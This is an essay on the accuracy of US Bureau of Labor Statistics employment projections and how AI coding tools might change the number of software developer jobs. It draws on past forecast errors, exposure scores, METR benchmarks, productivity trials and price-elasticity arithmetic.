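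Evaluations also tend to leave out the most informative occupations. Classification changes forced BLS to drop between 30% and 81% of occupations in the four editions that Rosenthal compared, and all of them in the projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010. Those projections cover the years when the internet spread through offices and shops. New technology creates job titles and merges old ones, so the jobs it changed most are probably over-represented among those that BLS could not evaluate.

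The latest evaluation is weaker evidence than its 820 occupations suggest, because they all went through the same pandemic and recovery and their errors are therefore related. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) explains that each edition of the projections predicts a single end point, not a series of forecasts whose average accuracy could be studied. For judging how well projections handle a new technology that spreads through many occupations at once, the latest evaluation is closer to one test than to 820.

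Staffing patterns were a larger source of error in BLS's 1984–95 projections than industry employment. When BLS recalculated the projections using the actual number of jobs in each industry but its own projected staffing patterns, the average error, weighted by employment, was 7.7%. With the actual staffing patterns and its own industry projections, the error was 5.6%. To project staffing patterns for software work, BLS has to decide how many developers a company will need once AI writes much of its code.

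Extrapolating from past trends would be no safer. Bishop and Carter's extrapolation was more accurate overall than the BLS projections, but it missed the slowdown in clerical jobs during the 1980s. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so employment figures up to that year showed almost none of the effect the machines would later have on office work.

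## Past predictions for jobs that technology was changing

In 2004, 86,300 Americans had jobs developing film and printing photographs. Digital cameras were about to replace most film cameras, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that these jobs would fall by 23.6% over ten years, but they fell by 67%. The average error across hundreds of occupations gives little idea of how wrong a projection can be in a case like this, so anyone judging the developer projection should also look at past projections for jobs that technology was changing or was expected to change.

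### Film processing

Machovec and colleagues use photographic workers as an example of how BLS handles a new technology when the evidence is clear. Past data showed no decline, but digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS analysts adjusted their model. They correctly predicted a decline but greatly underestimated it, projecting about 65,900 workers in 2014 when the actual number was 28,800.

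The 2007–09 recession explains little of the gap. BLS had expected total employment to grow by 13.0% from 2004 to 2014, but it grew by only 3.4%. If BLS had known this and kept the same projected share of jobs for photographic workers, it would have projected a 30% fall in their jobs.

Ten years later the decline was obvious in the data, but the next projection was still too cautious. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment would fall another 32.9% from 2014 to 2024, to about 19,300 workers. By 2023 there were 9,200. Assuming that the previous decade's fall would repeat would have given a projection of 9,600 for 2024. The same method would have been useless in 2004, because photo lab employment had not yet begun to fall. Developer employment was still growing in 2025, so extrapolating from past trends would also fail to predict a decline caused by AI.

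### Truck drivers and telemarketers

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years (Atalay 2020, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*). BLS did not adjust its projection for truck drivers because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay driverless trucks. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. As of 2025, driverless trucks had still not meaningfully affected employment (Machovec et al. 2025).

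The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was right about the technology, but its numbers for truck drivers were not especially accurate. In a 2022 BLS article, Handel, who co-wrote the study of changes within occupations, reviewed the record for jobs supposedly at risk from automation. He reports that BLS's 2019–29 projections put the number of heavy-truck drivers at 2.06 million in 2029. The occupation had already passed that number by 2023.

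Telemarketers, who sell things by phone, lost more jobs than BLS projected. Atalay reports that in 2010 BLS projected 7% more of them over the next decade, but their number fell by almost half. Two years earlier, BLS had projected an 11% decline for 2008–18, and the actual decline was 51%. Handel writes that BLS research mostly blamed caller ID and "do not call" registries, the lists of people who don't want sales calls, which suggests that automated calls weren't the main cause. Regulation therefore contributed to the loss of telemarketing jobs, although it had helped to protect truck drivers' jobs.

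### Software developers from 2014 to 2024

Dice's *Programming Jobs Face Potential Decline* (2015) reported that BLS expected 17% more developer jobs by 2024. BLS then split developers into two occupations. It counted 718,400 applications developers in 2014. Handel gives 394,800 systems software developers for 2008 and 421,300 for 2018, so 400,000 is a reasonable estimate for 2014. That makes about 1.12 million developers in 2014, and the BLS projection implies about 1.31 million in 2024. O*NET OnLine gives the actual 2024 number as 1,693,800, which is 51% growth.

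Part of that growth may come from changes in how BLS counted people. The Job Center of Wisconsin (2021), a state employment service, matches the two old developer occupations to today's developers and software testers combined. A strict comparison should therefore add testers to the 2024 figure, which makes the growth larger. Excluding programmers whom the statistics had come to count as developers would make it smaller. BLS had projected that the number of programmers would fall by only 8.0%, far less than it actually did.

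The table shows how much these choices matter. It uses the 2025 count of testers and gives a range for programmers because their number in 2014 was somewhere between the 2010 and 2018 counts.

| Who is in the comparison | Projected growth, 2014–24 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 17% | 51% |
| Developers, plus testers in 2024 | 17% | 68% |
| Developers and programmers | 11–12% | 23–33% |
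| Developers and programmers, plus testers in 2024 | 11–12% | 35–46% |

In every version, actual growth was two to four times what BLS had projected. Part of the error came from total employment growing about twice as fast as BLS had expected, which alone would have raised the projection for developers from 17% to about 24%. The rest came from BLS underestimating how many developers the economy would use.

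The previous decade was similar. BLS projected that employment of applications and systems developers combined would grow by 32% from 2008 to 2018, but it grew by 50%. The separate projections for each group were much less accurate. Employment of applications developers grew by 83% instead of the projected 34%, and that of systems developers by 7% instead of 30%.

BLS cut its projected growth in developer jobs from 30% in the 2010–20 edition to 17% in the 2014–24 edition, and the lower figure turned out to be too low. The recent cuts, from 26% to 10.2%, could also prove too deep. However, developers in 2014 had no tools that could write a working program from a plain description, so that decade is good evidence about demand for software but only weak evidence about automation.

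### How the predictors of mass automation did

BLS's critics have also made predictions, and the best known come from a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that first circulated in 2013. According to Atalay, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, on the advice of machine-learning experts. They then identified the features of work that separated the two groups, such as how much persuasion, originality and care for other people a job requires, and used them to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations would be automated within the next decade or two.

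*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, recounts an estimate that about 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. The probabilities are about whether machines could do the work, and employers may keep people in a job for years after a machine could do it. But many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and Handel tests it as one.

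#### Ranking occupations by risk

Atalay compared Frey and Osborne's scores with the growth of 100 groups of occupations from 2010 to 2019. BLS projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in growth (R²), the scores for 18.5%, and the two together for 33.9%. The scores therefore contained useful information that the BLS projections had missed.

The effect was modest. On Atalay's fitted line, an occupation with a 0% risk score increased its share of all jobs by 10.5% over the nine years, while one with a 100% score lost 12.2% of its share. A worker in a job with a score near 100% therefore had reason to expect slower growth, but not the job's disappearance. The scores also closely matched how routine each occupation was. Computers had been replacing routine work for decades, so part of the scores' success may come from a trend already under way.

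Broady and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2019–24 with 70 occupations. Average employment fell by 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. This seems to partly support Frey and Osborne, though the result depends heavily on how one counts. The averages give small occupations the same weight as large ones. Without fashion and other models, whose number rose by 131%, the high-risk average would be a fall of about 6%. The groups differ even less in the share of occupations that shrank: 21 of 36 at high risk, 11 of 18 at moderate risk and 8 of 16 at low risk.

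The 70 occupations are also an odd sample. They come from lists of the 40 jobs where Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was most useful and the 40 where it was least useful, and they include neither software developers nor programmers. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by 4% in the jobs where Copilot was most useful and fell by 1% in those where it was least useful. This supports BLS's warning that exposure ratings are not forecasts of employment. But ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so for most of that period employers could not have used such tools.

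Frey and Osborne also misjudged which work machines would be able to do next. They rated writers and editors among the safest occupations, with automation risks of about 4% and 6%, but both are on the list of jobs where Copilot is most useful. Risk scores depend on what forecasters expect machines to be able to do, and those expectations can be out of date within ten years.

#### Occupations that writers named as doomed

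Handel collected 27 occupations that four widely cited works on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk, and compared BLS's projections for 2008–18 with the actual results. The table shows eight of these occupations, along with the changes for 2019–24 that Broady and colleagues found in those they also covered. The last column leaves out self-employed people, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

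| Occupation | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 | Actual, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% | −9% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% | −7% |
| Warehouse and freight labourers | −1% | +27% | – |
| Heavy-truck drivers | +13% | +9% | – |
| Ticket agents | +8% | −21% | +3% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% | −6% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% | – |
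| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% | −51% |

Employment in all the listed occupations together grew by 7.5%, close to the projected 7.8% and slightly faster than employment as a whole. Handel concludes, correctly for the period he studied, that the predictions of mass job losses had little support. Although the projected total was accurate, the projections for single occupations had very large errors, which matter more to a student training for one occupation.

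Handel gives good reasons why automation destroys fewer jobs than people expect. Jobs involve a wider range of work than outsiders imagine, cheaper products can increase demand, and employers often give workers new tasks when a machine takes over old ones. For example, he cites other researchers' finding that lawyers spent only about 4% of their billed hours reviewing documents, the task most open to automation.

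Handel's employment data end in 2019, though, about three years before ChatGPT appeared. Interpreting was then one of the best examples of a job that had thrived despite automation. BLS projected that interpreter jobs would grow another 20% by 2029, but employers had cut them by 9% by 2024. Handel also wrote in 2022 that AI-written code often failed or needed people to correct it, but within a few years AI was writing much of the code at leading companies.

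### Sixty years of predicting the end of programming

People have predicted the end of programming for almost as long as companies have hired programmers. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (Gorelik, 2026) describes the hopes for COBOL, an early business language whose instructions read like English. People thought that if managers could read a program, they might be able to write one. Managers never took up COBOL, but many people who did not consider themselves programmers eventually wrote programs of some kind.

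In the 1960s the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon thought that the programming occupation was more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Willison reproduces a post in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls this prediction and calls advice against learning to code harmful. Employers at the time struggled to find enough programmers. The history *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* cites a 1967 *Fortune* article headlined "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers", and *The programmers* (Zell, 1968) described newspapers full of advertisements for well-paid programming jobs.

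Later attempts to automate parts of software work included computer-aided software engineering tools. In 2004, Goff argued in *The Extinction of the Programming Species* that programmers would soon be as extinct as blacksmiths because of how work itself was evolving, rather than outsourcing.

Whether Goff was right depends on who counts as a programmer. In 1999, the employer survey counted 528,600 programmers and 496,600 software engineers, who are now classified as developers. By 2024, the number of programmers had fallen by 77%, but the two occupations together had grown by roughly three-quarters, from about 1.03 million to 1.82 million. The two counts differ slightly in coverage, but not enough to change this overall result.

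These failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts the end of programming because a new tool has made coding easier, but they don't show that the next such prediction must fail. Each earlier tool still required a person to write exact instructions in a programming language, and current AI systems often don't.

### How hindsight distorts the comparison

Someone who picks cases after learning how they ended can support almost any conclusion. BLS staff explained their approach with photographic workers and truck drivers, which both make BLS look good because it foresaw the decline of photographic workers and sensibly ignored the hype about truck drivers. Atalay opened with telemarketers because the forecast for them was conspicuously wrong. Writers who argue that programmers are safe cite Simon and Goff but seldom mention typists or telephone operators, whose numbers fell by 80% and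 90% between 1999 and 2018.

Selecting the largest declines also makes forecasters look worse than they are. Even if BLS's projections were equally likely to be too high or too low, a list of the occupations that shrank most would mostly contain ones for which it had projected too many jobs. The example of photographic workers therefore can't establish that BLS generally underestimates technology's effect by a factor of three, and it doesn't justify multiplying other projected declines by three.

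Handel followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018 and found that 15% of them, mostly small ones, shrank by at least a quarter per decade. Among occupations with more than 250,000 workers, those that shrank this fast had only 5% of the jobs. On that record alone, a collapse in an occupation as large as software developers would be unusual. But computer programmers, the most similar occupation, had more than half a million workers in 1999 and then shrank by about 35% per decade.

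Whether a prediction seems right can also depend on when someone checks it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was pessimistic about radiologists' jobs over the next five to ten years. By Handel's figures, the number of radiologists rose from 36,493 that year to 37,068 in 2019. That refutes a claim of immediate collapse, but three years of data can't settle a forecast for five to ten years.

### Which of these jobs software development resembles

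The cases differ in ways that were visible when BLS made its projections, and these differences are more useful than the outcomes alone. The table compares four of the jobs with software development today.

| Job | Demand for the product | Legal position | Use of the technology at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic process workers | Collapsed as people stopped using film | No barrier to buying a digital camera | Already spreading fast |
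| Truck drivers | Growing | Safety rules slow driverless trucks | Barely begun |
| Telemarketers | Falling as firms found other ways to sell | Rules restrict the work itself | Caller ID and registries in use |
| Typists | Documents still needed, but office staff type their own | No barrier | Computers in most offices |
| Software developers | Growing so far | Few barriers to using AI for most code | Already spreading fast |

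AI coding, like digital cameras, has spread quickly and with little legal resistance. Developers therefore can't count on the delay that protected truck drivers, and BLS's good judgement about driverless trucks doesn't justify ignoring AI in programming. Change may be slower for software that has to pass safety checks, such as the code in medical devices or aircraft.

The photo labs are also a misleading comparison because their customers stopped wanting prints from film, so more productive workers could not have saved them. Customers still want software, and they may want much more of it if AI makes it cheaper. The growth in developer jobs after 2014 shows how strongly demand can rise, but developers then had no tool that could do so much of the work.

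Typists are a more worrying comparison. Companies kept producing letters and reports, but managers with computers no longer needed someone else to type them. COBOL's supporters hoped that the same would happen to programming, but it didn't, because writing the instructions was only part of the job. Someone still had to work out what the program should do, find out why it failed and change it when the business changed. Typists had much less work of this kind. Cheaper coding could again increase demand for developers if AI systems leave most of this work to people, but if AI takes it over as well, demand for developers could fall as it did for typists, even while the world uses far more software.

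## Estimating how much programming work AI does

Whether developer jobs decline as typist jobs did depends on how much of the work AI takes over. Researchers usually estimate this with an exposure score, which reflects how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up or people already use it for. To forecast employment, however, they need to know how much software each developer can produce. A high exposure score is compatible with either a small or a very large increase in that amount.

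### How researchers make an exposure score

Most exposure scores start from the lists of tasks in O*NET. Researchers rate each task, multiply the rating by the share of working time that the task takes, and add up the results:

exposure = Σ (task's share of working time × task's rating)

Several measures build on a scale from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) describes the scale as rating each task by whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

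Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, developed a second kind of score based on how people use Claude. In simplified form, a task gets 1 if people let Claude do it automatically, 0.5 if they work on it with Claude, and 0 if they hardly use Claude for it at work. The table applies both kinds of score to an invented developer with five tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Rating for what AI could do | Rating for observed use |
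|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Finding and fixing errors | 20% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Testing | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Working out what users need | 20% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agreeing on plans with colleagues | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure score** | | **70%** | **50%** |

Fixing errors adds 20 points to the theoretical score but only 10 to the observed score, because people still do this task together with AI. Neither score is the share of the job that AI does. A task counts in full toward the theoretical score if AI could halve the time it takes, so a developer with a theoretical score of 100% might still have half of her work left.

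### The BLS exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published exposure categories alongside its August 2026 projections. It combined five sets of scores from outside researchers to rate the exposure of each of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high.

Three of the five sets of estimates are theoretical. The oldest uses 2020 data on whether survey respondents thought ten applications of AI were related to the abilities a job requires. For the second, Eloundou and colleagues had experts and the model GPT-4 rate tasks. For the third, another team had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, rate them on nearly the same scale. The other two sets are based on observed use, from Anthropic's data on Claude and Microsoft's data on Copilot.

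These scores use different scales, so BLS converts each one into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It takes the median of each occupation's theoretical ranks and the median of its observed ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 95%, 90% and 60% and observed ranks of 98% and 84% gets medians of 90% and 91%. An algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. Where a source didn't cover an occupation, BLS estimated the missing rank from the other sources and the type of occupation. It did this for 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

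Ranks show only how occupations compare. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, every occupation would keep its rank and group. A student can use the groups to check whether one career is more exposed than another, but they don't give a forecaster a way to estimate how many developers a company will need.

The five sources are also less independent than they look. The team that used GPT-3.5 Turbo borrowed Eloundou's scale, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible. A flaw in the Eloundou study would therefore affect three of the five sources.

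For software work, the most serious limitation is that the theoretical scores are old. BLS says they reflect what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, a task was "directly exposed" on Eloundou's scale if a model limited to 2,000 words of input, with no access to recent facts, could speed it up. Such a model could suggest a short piece of code, but it couldn't read a large program, run it and correct its own mistakes, as AI agents now do.

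BLS also warns that all five sources treat the tasks in a job as independent and ignore bottlenecks. If AI triples the speed of writing code but one engineer still has to approve every change, the speed of approval limits how much software the team can release. The categories do not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that does the work instead.

### What people use Claude for at work

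Scores based on observed use avoid some of these problems because they draw on more recent behaviour. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated a score they call "observed exposure" from August and November 2025 records of Claude conversations and of requests that other companies' software sent to Claude. Computer programmers scored highest, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers had 67% coverage, and 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

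For computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94% and observed coverage was 33%. Some of the gap is probably automation that employers have yet to carry out, since new tools take time to spread, and companies may need special software or have to check the results. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills, which a language model could speed up but which they never saw Claude do.

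But part of the gap comes from how the two numbers are calculated. Work that people do together with Claude counts only half towards coverage, so if every developer used Claude as an assistant for every task, coverage would be about 50%. The measure also leaves out other companies' models, which many developers use.

The 75% for programmers could also be too high because a task counts as covered once Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it, even if most people in the occupation still do the task by hand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that neither observed source shows whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. The figure is for computer programmers, so it doesn't measure the share of software developers' work that AI does.

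#### The link with official projections and unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with the BLS projections for 2024–34. For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. An occupation with the programmers' 75% coverage would therefore have projected growth about 4.5 points lower over the decade than one with no coverage. They found no such link for Eloundou's theoretical scores alone. They see the result as some support for their measure, though they call the relationship slight. The support may be weaker than it seems, because BLS staff have used exposure scores to choose which occupations to examine. The result also reflects what BLS expected AI to do, and those expectations could be wrong.

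They also used the household survey to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups had grown slightly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have noticed if unemployment among exposed workers had doubled from 3% to 6%. They did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into exposed jobs.

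This is good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs in exposed occupations by early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about software jobs, because the exposed group also includes customer service staff, financial analysts and many others. Unemployment figures also don't count the jobs that employers don't fill after developers leave.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The nonprofit METR tests AI models directly on tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person would need for it. A model's task time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had task time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

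At that rate, the task time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so the mid-2023 scores are far out of date, and a lot could change between one annual BLS edition and the next. Extending the trend to 2035 would not be sensible, because ten years of it would multiply the horizon by about ten billion.

The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure between about 12 and 62 hours. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human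 Work* that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

#### Tasks without a checkable answer

Most of METR's tasks have an answer that a computer can check. A developer can often check that an error is fixed by running a test, but a test can't determine what a hospital's booking system should do. METR therefore added some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

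Those are only two tasks, and neither is ordinary software work. AI performance on them is also improving. Faisal reports that METR rated one recent model "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. For now, though, a developer's work on problems with checkable answers is much easier to automate than deciding what to build.

Results inside companies also fall well short of the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI and Google data on work their own staff gave to AI to find the length of task that models completed 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

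The ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores from another index of AI capability into METR's measure. Staff may also give AI vague or badly explained tasks that no benchmark would include. But even if the ratios were five times too high, the benchmark would still overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete more than sixfold. Despite the 27-hour figure, a company that gives AI three days of a developer's ordinary work probably won't get a finished result.

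### How much code AI writes

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers had to approve that code. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The figures are not comparable because "significantly assisted" can include code that a person mostly wrote.

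*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, states that AI wrote most of the production code at DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Production code is the code that runs in real products and systems. However, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The 88% doesn't measure how much labour AI saved, because it counts a change that needed one sentence of instruction the same as one that an engineer spent a day rewriting. DeepMind also found no significant speedup in its AI research from start to finish. This suggests that faster coding doesn't automatically speed up the whole job. But AI research also depends on computing power, so DeepMind's developers may have become more productive without the research moving faster.

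#### Why eight times the code is not eight times the output

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Merging means adding code to the shared version of a program. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated what this implied for an Anthropic researcher's total output, but others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

He began with a standard economic model in which coding and other work both contribute to output:

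increase in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't speed up anything else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Each additional line of code is worth less than the one before, because planning and experiments haven't grown along with it.

Kwa also considered whether coding and other work have to grow in proportion. In that case, AI could not have increased the amount of code eightfold. Even if coding took no time, researchers who had spent half their time on it could only double their other work, so they could only use twice as much code. Anthropic's staff must therefore be writing code they would not have written before.

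Some of that code may not be worth much. Kwa says colleagues at METR now build project web pages and diagrams that they would never have made by hand. AI probably speeds up unimportant code most, and allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa takes a figure of 1.83 times as many lines from a small and imprecise sample. If that figure is right, the eightfold increase in lines of code shrinks to 4.4 and the increase in output to roughly twofold. His central estimate is about 2.5.

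In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's own staff gave a higher estimate of the increase, with a median of four times. Kwa rightly discounts such answers, because developers have badly misjudged their own speed before.

### Trials with and without AI

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

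METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results METR (2026) published and the change in output per hour calculated from them.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Implied change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
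| Late 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

Both confidence intervals for late 2025 include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have had no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

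Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces her total time from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers find no effect. But she might never have spent 20 hours on that task without AI, in which case the 18 hours are not a real saving.

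TFD's (2026) reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found further evidence that the missing tasks matter. The average speed gain was 6%, but it was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers could evidently predict roughly where AI would help, so the tasks they held back probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted.

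METR calls its data only very weak evidence for how much the effect of AI has grown. Measuring time has also become harder because developers often work on something else while an AI agent runs. METR has considered having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from choosing between tasks. But the developers who rely most on AI, whose productivity may have changed most, would then be even less willing to join.

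### The number a job forecast needs

A forecaster needs to know output per developer to turn demand for software into a number of jobs. Output per developer is the amount of useful software an average developer produces in a given time, including time spent on planning, meetings and checking as well as coding. It can't be calculated from an exposure score. The table uses the invented developer from earlier, whose theoretical score was 70%, and shows four ways AI might change work that used to take her 100 hours.

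| Effect of AI | Hours now needed | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Halves coding, fixing and testing, but adds 20 hours of checking | 85 | +18% |
| Halves coding, fixing and testing | 65 | +54% |
| Cuts coding by 90% and halves fixing and testing | 53 | +89% |
| Does all coding, fixing and testing without her | 30 | +233% |

Her theoretical score is 70% in every row, because a task counts the same whether AI halves the time it takes or cuts that time to zero. In the last row, the 30 hours she spends talking to users and colleagues limit her output per hour, which can rise further only if AI speeds up those conversations too or she builds more software from each of them.

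The published estimates for real developers are almost as far apart. METR's late-2025 results imply gains of 4% and 22%, while Kwa's central estimate is 150%. Spread over ten years, a 22% gain from AI would add 2.0% a year to output per developer, and a 150% gain would add 9.6%. In the example at the beginning, where demand for software didn't respond, about two extra points of growth a year turned a 10% rise in jobs into a 9% decline.

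METR's figures come closest to measuring productivity directly, but they cover volunteers, selected tasks and tools that are now a year old. Kwa's estimate is more recent and covers the whole job, but he calculated it from lines of code at one leading AI company, and a bank with 30-year-old systems may gain much less. BLS would also need to know how fast output per developer will grow until 2035, and how much of that growth will exceed the past trend already in its projection. A forecaster who cites exposure scores or the share of code that AI writes, but gives no figure for output per developer, has not yet estimated AI's effect on the number of jobs.

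## Working out whether cheaper software means fewer developers

If AI lets each developer produce twice as much software, employers could make the same amount with half as many developers. But software also becomes cheaper to make, so customers may buy more of it. If they buy more than twice as much, employers need more developers than before. A forecaster who knows only how much AI raises output per developer can't tell whether the number of jobs will rise or fall.

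### The basic formula

Suppose 100 developers make 100 units of software a year, and AI then doubles what each of them can make. If wages stay the same, the labour in each unit costs half as much, and if sellers pass on the whole saving, the price halves too. Customers would have to buy 200 units a year to keep all 100 developers in work.

How much they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. Call the elasticity e, and let A be the factor by which output per developer rises. Dividing the price by A makes customers buy A^e times as much software, if e is the same at every price. Each developer makes A times as much, so the number of developers changes by a factor of A^e ÷ A. Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as a larger population, and G stands for that growth:

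employment after ÷ employment before = G × A^(e − 1)

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition that matters most. Productivity growth adds jobs if e is above 1 and removes them if e is below 1. With no other growth in demand (G = 1), employment becomes the following multiple of its old level:

| Elasticity (e) | Output per developer doubles (A = 2) | Output per developer quadruples (A = 4) |
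|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

A larger productivity gain magnifies the effect on jobs, whether employment rises or falls. Bessen therefore rejects the common view that faster technical change must destroy more jobs.

The BLS projection of 10.2% more developers would require an elasticity of about 1.14 if output per developer doubled and nothing else changed demand, or about 1.07 if output per developer quadrupled. Small errors in the elasticity can outweigh the projected growth. If output per developer quadrupled, an elasticity of 0.9 would mean 13% fewer developers, and an elasticity of 1.2 would mean 32% more.

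The target of 10.2% more developers is easier to reach if demand for software also grows for reasons other than lower prices. If customers would want 30% more software by 2035 even at today's prices, an elasticity of only 0.76 would be enough to reach it with A at 2. Developer jobs can therefore grow even when demand responds weakly to price.

### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that the price falls as fast as output per developer rises, but in practice it may fall much less. The next table keeps A at 2 and e at 1.5 and changes one assumption at a time.

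| Assumption | Fall in price | Change in developer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls in step with productivity | 50% | +41% |
| Developers' wages rise by 10% | 45% | +23% |
| Sellers pass on half the saving | 25% | −23% |
| Developers' pay is 40% of the price | 20% | −30% |

#### Pay as part of the price

The last row most weakens the case that demand will grow enough to protect developers' jobs. A company that sells software also pays for marketing, customer support, security and computers to run it on. If developers' pay makes up 40% of the price, doubling their output cuts the price by only 20%, and demand would need an elasticity of about 3.1 to keep employment steady.

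The 40% is invented, and the true share varies widely. It should be higher where a bank or manufacturer employs developers to write software for its own use, since the company has no sales costs to cover. AI could also make support and marketing cheaper, but companies have to pay for the AI, which reduces the saving.

#### Profits and wages

A seller with few competitors can keep its prices up and take the saving as profit. It may still use AI to improve the product, which attracts customers much as a lower price would. Customers who could build a replacement may force the seller to charge less. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) point out in *The Customer Is the Builder* that a credible option to build changes the value of buying even before anyone cancels a subscription.

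Changes in wages tend to dampen changes in the number of jobs. If employers want more developers, pay rises and software doesn't get as cheap. If they need fewer, pay may fall, which makes developers worth hiring for more projects. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives another reason pay might rise. When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, she can spend more time on the others and do them better, which makes her more valuable to her employer.

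#### Bottleneck tasks

The value of A is also easy to get wrong, because AI speeds up some stages of software work much more than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (versions published for people to use) by only 30%.

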